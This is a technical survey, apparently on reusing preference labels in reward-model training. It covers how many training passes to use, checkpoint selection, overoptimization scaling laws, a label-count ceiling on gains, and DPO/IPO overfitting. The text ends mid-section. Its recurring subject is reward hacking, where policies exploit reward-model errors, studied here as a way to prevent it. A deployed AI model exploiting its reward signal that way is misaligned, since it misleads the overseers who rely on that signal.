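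With the standard pairwise method, going from 300 to 5,000 passes raised success rates on seven of the eight tasks. The eighth was already at 98% and did not change. The average rose from 40% to 57%, while doubling the number of labels at 300 passes raised the average only to 44%. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite, that new labels helped far more than new passes.

The paper's own method had more mixed results. It arranges the clips in ranked lists and replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function. More passes helped on five tasks and hurt on three. On lever pulling, the success rate fell from 96% to 83%. A variant that kept the ranked lists and the exponential improved on all eight tasks.

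Training for 5,000 passes is less extreme than it sounds, because the batch size was 512, so all 500 comparisons fit in one batch and each pass was a single update. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trained a small language model on about 1,000 human comparisons in batches of eight, so three passes would have taken about 380 updates. Choi and colleagues' shorter schedule of 300 passes made only 300 updates, and it probably ended well before the networks had learned all they could from the labels.

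The policy also had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, because it learned only from a fixed set of recorded movements and could not try new ones during training. A language model in reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, so the benefit of thousands of passes may not carry over.

### What recent reward models use

Most published recipes for language reward models use one to three passes, and some teams have tested the number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and found that one pass worked better than longer schedules. *OSReward* (2026), whose reward models judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, trained for three passes but kept the checkpoint from the end of the first because performance levelled off there. The extra passes wasted computation but did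 not make performance collapse.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports training reward models for two passes with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. Validation loss settled during the second pass, and a third brought no improvement. The researchers used one pass when training all the weights, on the grounds that full training overfits more easily.

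Other papers chose the number of passes as a precaution or by default. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its scalar reward models for one pass because earlier work, including that of Zhu and colleagues, had found overfitting after the first pass. It trained its generative reward models, which express a judgment in words, for three. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) used one pass. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used two, with adapters, and describes the short schedule as a way to avoid brittle reward patterns.

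Some of these teams took the number from the same few earlier papers, so counting recipes overstates the evidence for one pass. *A Long Way to Go* reports a study of training dynamics that ran reward models for five passes, more than usual, and accuracy on held-out labels didn't fall significantly.

### What might reconcile the results

Learning rate is the explanation with the best support, because Malik and colleagues varied it together with the number of passes and found that a second pass helped or hurt depending on the learning rate. A high rate could explain the collapse at Cohere, where the first stage peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the highest rate in that experiment. This is a conjecture, because the collapse may have occurred under other settings and batch size also matters. A high rate also cannot explain every case, since the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model did best with one pass at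 a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Differences in label noise are broadly consistent with these results. The gold model and the robot script gave noise-free labels, and extra passes in those studies were harmless or mostly helpful. Zhu and colleagues used noisy gold labels and saw overfitting after one or two passes, as theory predicts. But GPT-4o's judgments surely contain errors too, and a second pass over them helped at moderate learning rates.

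None of these experiments varied label noise and the number of passes together. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on deliberately flipped labels, but the ones they report were trained for a single pass. Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of their labels but did not combine this with the longer training. Testing both together would take few resources. A team could label data with a gold reward model, flip none, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels, and train reward models on them for one to four passes at several learning rates.

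There is little evidence on the effect of model size. The reward models of Zhu and colleagues all began to overfit at about the same point, despite a 24-fold difference in size. The 72-billion-parameter result is a single result with its own data and settings. It is plausible that adapters tolerate more passes than full training because they have fewer weights with which to memorize, but the researchers who relied on this belief didn't report a matched comparison.

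OpenAI tested the effect of near-duplicates directly when it shuffled its rankings, and the reward model overfit in a single pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* adds that the model tended to overfit after one pass anyway, so repeating answers within a pass had the same effect as starting another pass. If the same answers keep recurring in a dataset, one pass through it may amount to three or four. It is unknown whether this explains the differences between studies, because few of them report how often answers or prompts recur.

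Dataset size matters partly because it sets the number of updates in a pass. Small datasets might need more passes to finish learning, and the robot results seem to fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues tested the same idea on 2,000 comparisons of language model outputs and found no evidence for it. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the second pass added 3.5 points on the larger dataset and 1.1 on the smaller one at the same learning rate, but the datasets also differed in content and in who had judged the answers.

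Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Loss can worsen while ranking accuracy holds steady, so two teams could draw opposite conclusions from the same run if one tracked loss and the other accuracy. The gap between measures is especially wide in supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that with 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest by about the second pass and then rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while a judge's ratings of the answers held steady or improved through the eighth pass.

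*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar split for models trained on long worked solutions. One reason was that the models finished only 24% of their answers after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. These results are only an analogy for reward models. Overconfidence in a model that writes answers may do no harm if the answers are good, but overconfidence in a reward model directly affects the signal that trains the policy.

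### Choosing the number of passes on held-out labels

No single number of passes suits every setup, so it makes sense to try several and compare the results on labels kept out of training. These labels are also scarce, and choosing among many checkpoints reuses them.

Suppose a team has 500 held-out comparisons and 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

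√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about two percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning checkpoint would therefore appear to have an accuracy of about 73.8%, which is 3.8 points too high.

If the checkpoints' errors have correlation ρ, the bias shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 1.2 points. Adding labels reduces the bias slowly. With independent errors, the team would need about 7,300 held-out comparisons to bring it down to one point, which would cost roughly $9,500 at $1.30 each.

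Real validation sets can be smaller than 500. The harm recovery project held out 113 of 1,130 human comparisons and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on them. With 113 labels, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. In a later reinforcement learning stage, *OSReward* used about 200 validation items to choose among roughly 15 saved checkpoints.

If the checkpoints are equally good, picking the one that scored highest by luck doesn't harm the policy. It does harm if the team believes the inflated score, or if luck makes a worse checkpoint outscore a better one. The second risk can be judged by counting only the comparisons on which two checkpoints disagree. If they disagree on 50 of 500 comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √50/500, or 1.4 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a 3.5-point gain from a second pass, but not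 a 1-point gain.

A team with a small dataset can get more out of its labels through cross-validation. The team divides the labels into five parts, trains five reward models, each on four of the parts, and tests each model on the remaining part, so every label is used for testing once. With 1,130 labels, the standard error falls from 4.3 points to about 1.4, although the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five models share training data. The team then trains a final reward model on all the labels, using the number of passes that did best in the tests. Cross-validation takes five times the computation, which is little for a small reward model, and requires no extra annotation.

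How the team divides the labels into training and test sets also matters. If nearly identical prompts appear in both, memorized answers will look like real learning and the test will favor too many passes. To reduce this risk, OpenAI's researchers removed prompts with long shared beginnings and put all of a user's prompts in the same set. They also trained reward models on four of five groups of labelers and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unfamiliar labelers and 72.4% for those whose labels were in the training data, a drop that a test set from the same labelers would not have shown.

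The simplest protection against an inflated score is to choose the checkpoint on one set of held-out labels and measure it once on another. But teams usually look at the result, change the recipe and test again, so the second set gradually influences their choices too. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to slow this influence.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the team's access to the reserved labels. For each checkpoint, it compares accuracy on the labels the team can see with accuracy on the reserve. If the two are close, it returns the visible figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the reserve. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the reserve figure with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Adding noise to the threshold too makes the rule harder to exploit. With a threshold of four points,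 a checkpoint that scores 71% on the visible labels and 70% on the reserve would usually get 71%. One that scores 76% and 70% would get an answer near 70%, which would show the team that the visible score was too high. Once the budget runs out, the team needs new labels for the reserve.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the reserve needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided few of them exceed the threshold. In a demonstration with random class labels, reusing a holdout set in the ordinary way made a classifier look clearly better than chance, while using Thresholdout did not.

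A team would have to adapt the method for reward models. If the visible labels are the ones that trained the reward model, a checkpoint that has memorized them will exceed the threshold every time and quickly use up the budget. The visible labels should therefore come from a separate validation set. Formally guaranteeing accuracy to within five points over 20 questions would also take thousands of reserved labels. With 500 reserved labels, the method is still a useful discipline but has little formal support.

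The most accurate reward model may not be the best one for training a policy, even if accuracy is measured perfectly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared several 44-million-parameter reward models, each trained for five passes on noise-free labels. Small differences in validation loss didn't predict which models would lead to overoptimization, and the one with the highest loss avoided it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, but their models covered a much wider range of losses. Held-out labels can probably show that a number of passes is bad, but not which of two decent numbers is better.

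To make that last choice, a team could run best-of-16 with the one-pass and two-pass reward models and ask people to compare the winning answers. Collecting 400 new comparisons would cost $520 and give a standard error of 2.5 points. The new labels would also cover the kind of answers that optimization favors, which the original held-out set does not.

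## How far a policy can be optimized against a reward model built from few labels

Even a carefully chosen reward model makes errors, and a policy trained on it drifts toward outputs that the reward model scores too high. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a language model answers a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Their reward model picked a sponge from 10 answers but a muddled sentence about tornadoes from 100. Between those two picks, the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

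More labels make a reward model more accurate, so a policy can move further from the reference policy before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. A 2026 theorem quantifies how much further. It matters for reuse because its limit depends on how many labels a team has and does not include the number of passes over them.

### Selection on error

Suppose a reward model scores an output as X + Z, where X is the output's gold reward and Z is the model's error. The output with the highest score probably has both a high X and a favorable Z. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n sampling as a case of this "winner's curse".

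The effect is easy to calculate if X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Write X as a fixed share λ of the score plus a remainder, and choose λ so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. The covariance of X with the score is Var(X), and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z), so

λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every proxy reward. Each extra point of proxy reward therefore comes with λ more points of gold reward on average. If the two variances are equal, λ is one half, and outputs with a proxy reward of 3 have an average gold reward of 1.5.

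The table shows best-of-n sampling when Var(X) and Var(Z) are both 1, and what happens to the gold reward if Var(Z) rises to 3.

| Outputs drawn | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold reward if Var(Z) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.62 |

A reward model that memorizes noise has a larger error variance. As the last column shows, the policy then needs 100 draws to achieve the gain it previously got from 16. But λ is always positive, so the gold reward keeps rising however large the error variance is. Gao and colleagues, who proved this identity, concluded that something else must have made the gold reward fall in their experiments. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) likewise finds that picking the maximum under normally distributed errors reproduces the shortfall in gold reward but cannot produce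 the fall.

The gain from best-of-n also grows more slowly as n increases. The best of n normal draws lies on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any selection rule can achieve. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1 for large n, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

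Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured selection on error in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check, a variance ratio like λ predicted how much of a winner's lead would remain on other questions, with an average error of 0.06. It overestimated that share when the true effects had heavy tails.

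### Why the gold reward can fall

The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors are concentrated in the answers that optimization makes more likely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Chance of drawing it | True quality | Rank by proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 2 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 3 |
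| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1 |

The reward model orders the two common answers correctly and overrates only the rare one, C. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4, because a few draws usually include answer A. Each further draw raises the chance of including C, which the reward model then scores highest. By n = 19 average quality has fallen below 0.74, and at n = 100 it is 0.47. Held-out labels would hardly reveal the problem, since only 4% of random pairs contain C.

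An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model selects the same outputs as a perfect one if it overrates every output by the same amount. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the gold reward: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

Independent errors can also undo the gain if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has a much heavier tail than true quality, the average gold reward of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. This happens because very high scores then almost always come from very large errors. Independent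 errors can't push the average below the reference policy's level, though, because for any given error a better output still scores higher.

A KL penalty doesn't help much when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can put a tiny probability on outputs with extreme scores, which raises the average proxy reward without limit while the KL divergence stays near zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a stricter penalty, based on Rényi divergence, does limit this increase.

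Real reward models probably don't have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 language model outputs with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They therefore suspect that the falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on quality, so that outputs with large favorable errors tend to be bad.

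Changes in the kind of output could create this dependence. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is as accurate as desired on past data, yet none of the benefit it predicts for the option it recommends is real. The model is much less accurate around that option than over the past data as a whole. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, make a similar argument about reward models, whose labels cover only a small region of possible outputs.

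Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, found in simulated robots that errors in the reward signal can shrink the gain from optimization or make performance worse. A simulator predicted the result of each candidate action, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted score. The team added controlled errors to the simulator. Over 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an exact one, so on average the errors removed only part of the gain. But when the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The team singled out this task and several others because they showed the effect strongly, and ran it only ten times at each setting.

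### The first scaling laws

Gao and colleagues turned the rise and fall into formulas. In their main runs they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against reward models of different sizes, each trained on 90,000 noise-free labels from the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the gold reward starts at zero, these formulas fit it well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

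reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With a larger α, the true reward rises more steeply at first, and with a larger β, it starts to fall sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy reward's slope and α to the ordinary effect of selecting on a noisy score, and β mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

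The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

A team should stop optimizing where the slope of the gold reward is zero. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β), while reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, with a gold reward of 1.25. Halving β doubles the gold reward at the peak and moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take around 200 billion samples. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make an easily reachable best-of-n peak impractical to reach.

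Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. More labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not change as regularly with the number of labels as they had with model size. Reward models of all sizes needed roughly 2,000 labels to do noticeably better than chance, and larger ones generally improved faster after that. The researchers warned that this shared threshold might be specific to their setup, because it contradicted other internal OpenAI results.

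"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. The researchers had expected the larger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. Two sizes are thin evidence, but the result suggests that the safe amount of optimization depends more on the reward model and its labels than on the policy.

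In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early. At any given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a different account, in which a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization even at the same divergence but may need more training steps. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with one policy size and one reward model size, and they cautioned that their result could be sensitive to training settings. If their result holds generally, a team still has to decide when to stop optimizing, because the penalty doesn't make the reward model more reliable.

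### A ceiling set by the number of labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the stopping point should depend on the number of labels. Its theoretical model treats alignment as picking one output from a very large collection. Each output has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each output is suitable with probability p.

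The labels compare M pairs of outputs, which someone chose without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The reference policy also chooses without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the labels in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats. Its gain is its average gold reward minus μ, and the theorem states that

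gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This combines two separate limits, and whichever is lower applies.

The limit from K is a general fact about KL divergence. Under the reference policy, the chosen output's reward is normally distributed. A standard inequality restricts how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

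M limits the policy because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and the labels carry no information about any others, so every other output has an expected reward of μ. The policy can do no better than the best labeled output that suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean, and the extra 1 in the theorem allows for choosing an average output instead.

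This counting argument would hold even if the labels revealed the exact gold reward of every output they included. The ceiling therefore comes from how few outputs the labels cover, not from noise in the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-designed dataset can get within a constant factor of the ceiling. One such dataset compares every pair among √(2M) outputs once. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 outputs, and noise-free labels give their full order. If all of them suit the prompt and K is large enough, the best one is on average about 3.2σ above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 5.2σ. With noisy labels, the policy can rank the outputs by how many comparisons they won, and the loss from ranking mistakes shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

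The table gives the ceiling for p = 1, the most favorable case. The second column is log(1 + 2M), the divergence beyond which the labels become the tighter limit.

| Labels | Useful divergence | Ceiling on the gain | Cost at $1.30 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | $780 |
| 4,800 | 9.2 nats | 4.3σ | $6,240 |
| 38,400 | 11.2 nats | 4.7σ | $49,920 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | $390,000 |

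Collecting 500 times as many labels raises the ceiling by only 37%, but the ceiling is already high with the smaller number of labels. A policy that averaged 3.8σ above the reference policy would beat nearly everything the reference policy produces.

The formula also suggests a limit on how far to optimize. Doubling the number of labels adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the useful divergence. Doubling n in best-of-n sampling adds the same amount, so a team with twice as many labels could draw about twice as many candidates. The rule doesn't carry over as simply to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence for the same improvement.

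The budget is sensitive to p, which nobody knows how to measure. With p = 0.01, the useful divergence for 600 labels drops from 7.1 nats to 2.6, and the ceiling from 3.8σ to 2.3σ. The theory is therefore better for predicting how the budget should grow than for setting its size.

### More passes under the same ceiling

The theorem doesn't restrict how the policy uses the labels. A team could train a reward model for one pass or 5,000, smooth the labels, average several models, or train the policy directly on the comparisons. All of these methods use the same M labels, so within the theoretical model none of them can raise the ceiling. This is an inference from the proof by Aouad and colleagues, who don't discuss repeated passes. It is consistent with the earlier finding that four passes over 2,000 labels gave no more gold reward than one.

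Extra passes over the labels could still help a policy that is well below the ceiling. A reward model may have learned little from its labels after one pass, and a second could bring it closer to what the labels allow. The theorem can't show whether this happens, because it limits the best possible result, not the typical one.

The proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable shows that a good reward model would score each output by its expected gold reward given all the labels. An output that has won a single comparison, for example, would score only a little above average. With these scores, any policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so optimizing harder never lowers the gold reward. The gain levels off once the policy has used all the information in the labels.

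With the logistic loss, a first pass over the labels may bring the reward model's scores closer to their ideal values, but a tenth may carry them well past, because repeated passes keep widening the gap between two outputs that were compared only once. In this theoretical model, the gain stops growing because labels are scarce, and it can reverse because of how the reward model turns those labels into scores.

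The theorem's most unrealistic assumption is that rewards are independent, so that a label on one answer gives no information about any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalize. Suppose gold reward depended on a single known feature, such as how formal an answer is, and the labels were needed only to learn whether people wanted more or less of it. A few dozen labels would be enough, and the policy could then gain σ√(2K) for any K, well above the theorem's ceiling.

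Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar model and name its assumption of independent rewards as a limitation, because it rules out generalization. They extend their result to clusters of outcomes, where outcomes in the same cluster share a reward and rewards are independent across clusters. If we apply this idea to labels, M comparisons would cover at most 2M clusters, but each cluster could contain a vast number of outputs. Aouad and colleagues represent generalization only through p, which they call a stylized measure of how much suitable answers overlap between prompts.

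The theorem also doesn't account for pretraining. A pretrained language model can often tell a good answer from a bad one without any preference data, but in the theoretical model a team with no labels can gain nothing. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover teams that use early labels to decide which outputs to compare next.

These objections count more against the exact formula than against the inference about reuse. Training again on the same labels adds no new information about what people want, whatever the structure of the rewards. But without independence, there is no general reason to expect the ceiling to grow as slowly as √log M, and a reward model that generalizes well might extract much more from its existing labels.

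### Tests from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired the answers without reusing any, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each model to pick the highest-scoring of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

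With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, the curve a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, one based on √M 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%. Across all ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, the √log M curve explained 94.7% to 99.2%. The noisy labels were drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and about a third differed from the noise-free ones.

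The results are strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. Between 600 and 300,000 labels, √log M plotted against log M departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its range. In all four settings with the smallest reward model, a statistical test could not separate the two curves, and log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The test favored √log M for the two larger models with noise-free labels.

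The good fit doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the theorem either. Every answer in the training data appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, the winner of a pair would lie 0.56σ above the mean on average, and nothing would distinguish one winner from another, however many pairs were added. For answers to new prompts, which appeared in no comparisons, the predicted gain would be zero. The gains in the experiment must have come from generalization, which the theoretical model mostly leaves out. The gold rewards also weren't quite normal. On the four prompts the team examined, very good answers were rarer than in a normal distribution.

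The range of optimization was also limited, since choosing among 8,192 answers reaches a divergence of about 8.0 nats. If p were 1, divergence would be the tighter limit for any dataset of more than about 1,500 labels, and labels beyond that could not raise the ceiling. The gold reward kept improving up to 300,000 labels, so either p was below about 0.005 or the reward models had not reached the ceiling.

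No policy was trained in these experiments. The second optimization method, exponential tilting, reweighted the same 8,192 answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. In real training, a policy can produce answers that the reference policy would almost never write, and a reward model's errors are most likely to matter on those answers. The experiments also leave out biases that human labelers share, because all the labels came from the gold model.

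The most important limitation for the question of reuse is that every reward model trained for a single pass. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, which covered only two prompts, allowed one update, and the largest, which covered 1,000 prompts, allowed 500. Because labels, updates and prompts increased together, the experiment can't show which of them raised the gold reward. Some of the apparent benefit of more labels may have come from more training, which extra passes could provide without new labels.

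A simple check would be to train reward models on 4,800 of these comparisons, which give eight updates per pass, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes, and compare their peak gold reward with that of models trained once on 9,600 to 76,800 comparisons. If repeated passes closed most of the gap to the larger datasets, the measured curve would partly reflect too little training. If they closed almost none of it, as with the four passes over 2,000 labels, the case that the labels themselves set the limit would be much stronger.

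## Training the policy directly on the comparisons

A team that uses a separate reward model decides how many passes that model makes over the labels, and then how far the policy moves from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With DPO, the team makes only one decision about how long to train, because each extra pass over the labels also optimizes the policy further.

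### How the policy becomes the reward model

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. For a given prompt and reward r, the ideal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

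So every policy is the ideal policy for some reward, and the change in each output's probability since the start of training reveals what that reward is. Z is impractical to calculate, since it sums over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. Let h be the change in the log odds of the chosen output over the rejected one:

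h = log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected))

The implied reward gap is βh, and the logistic loss becomes

loss = log(1 + e^(−βh))

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores. If β is 0.1, an implied gap of one point means h = 10, which multiplies the odds of the chosen output by about 22,000. The change per word can still be small, since making each word of a 200-word answer about 5% more likely has roughly the same effect.

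DPO merges two of the four kinds of reuse. The policy generates no new outputs to be scored during training, but each pass over the comparisons still pushes it toward outputs with a higher implied reward. Fitting the labels more closely therefore also moves the policy further from its starting point.

Later passes also draw more on different labels. Each label affects the update in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(βh)). A comparison that the policy ranks wrongly by one point (βh = −1) has a weight of 0.73, and one that it ranks correctly by three points (βh = 3) has a weight of 0.05. After a pass or two, much of the training signal comes from the comparisons the policy still gets wrong, which include both difficult cases and the labelers' mistakes.

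### When one label looks like certainty

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty in DPO can fail to constrain the policy. If everyone prefers output A to output B, fitting the data requires a preference probability of 100%, which no finite reward gap gives. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, which pushes the policy's probability of producing B toward zero, whatever the value of the KL coefficient β.

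Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three labelers will all choose A 51% of the time. Most pairs have only one label, so they always look unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log odds. The usual objective values an improvement in an output's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% at 2.3, but an improvement from 50% to 60% at only 0.4. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), values the probability itself, so the same improvements count for 0.009 and 0.1. Up to a constant factor, its loss on a label is

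loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

This loss has a finite target, h = 1/(2β). Further passes over a label have no effect once h reaches the target, and they lower h if it overshoots. The implied reward gap at the target is always 0.5, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 62%. For a pair with one label, IPO therefore has the same target as DPO with a soft label of 0.62.

The table shows how the two methods respond to repetition when the reference policy produces A and B equally often and a single label favors A. It gives the probability of A under idealized training with infinitely small steps, where t is the total amount of training.

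| Training t | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63% | 62% | 51% |
| 10 | 95% | 68% | 62% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 73% | 62% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

If 80% of people really prefer A, the KL-penalized objective calls for a probability of 80% at β = 1 and 53% at β = 10. DPO pushes the probability past both values and keeps raising it. But a strong penalty slows the rise greatly. At β = 10, reaching 99% would take a t of about 5 × 10¹⁷. The claim that β makes no difference holds only at the endpoint, which a short training run may never approach.

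The experiments in the IPO paper come much closer to that endpoint. In one, the dataset had a single label for each pair of three outputs, and the labels were consistent with one ranking. Training took 18,000 updates with nine labels each, so it used every label about 54,000 times. It also used Adam, an optimizer that enlarges small gradients, which shortens the slow final stretch. DPO put all its probability on the top output at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

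Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may protect the policy from overfitting, because in practice teams regularize the reward model and its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection, although early stopping can replace some of it. The protection also weakens if the reward model is trained for many passes.

### What the labels leave undetermined

IPO limits the gap between two labeled outputs, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that its loss controls only the ratio of their probabilities, not how likely either one is. The policy could make both a thousand times less likely and move the probability to an output that nobody has compared, and the loss would be the same. The IPO paper proves that the loss has a unique solution if the comparisons cover everything the reference policy can produce,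 but such coverage is impossible for long answers.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example with three answers and two contradictory labels, one marking the first answer as better than the second and the other marking it as worse. DPO's loss is lowest whenever these two answers are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them achieves this, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which appears in neither label.

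The team also trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree. It first imitated three example paths and then learned from a single comparison. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the data, and the probability of the preferred path often fell. One comparison is a deliberately extreme case, and DPO's results varied a lot between runs. But language models have the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of comparisons and practically unlimited possible answers.

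*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's objective as an output's average chance of beating comparison outputs drawn from a chosen sampling distribution, minus a KL penalty. When labels are reused, that distribution stays fixed while the policy moves away from it. Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs could constrain the answers it has started to produce.

### A peak within the first pass

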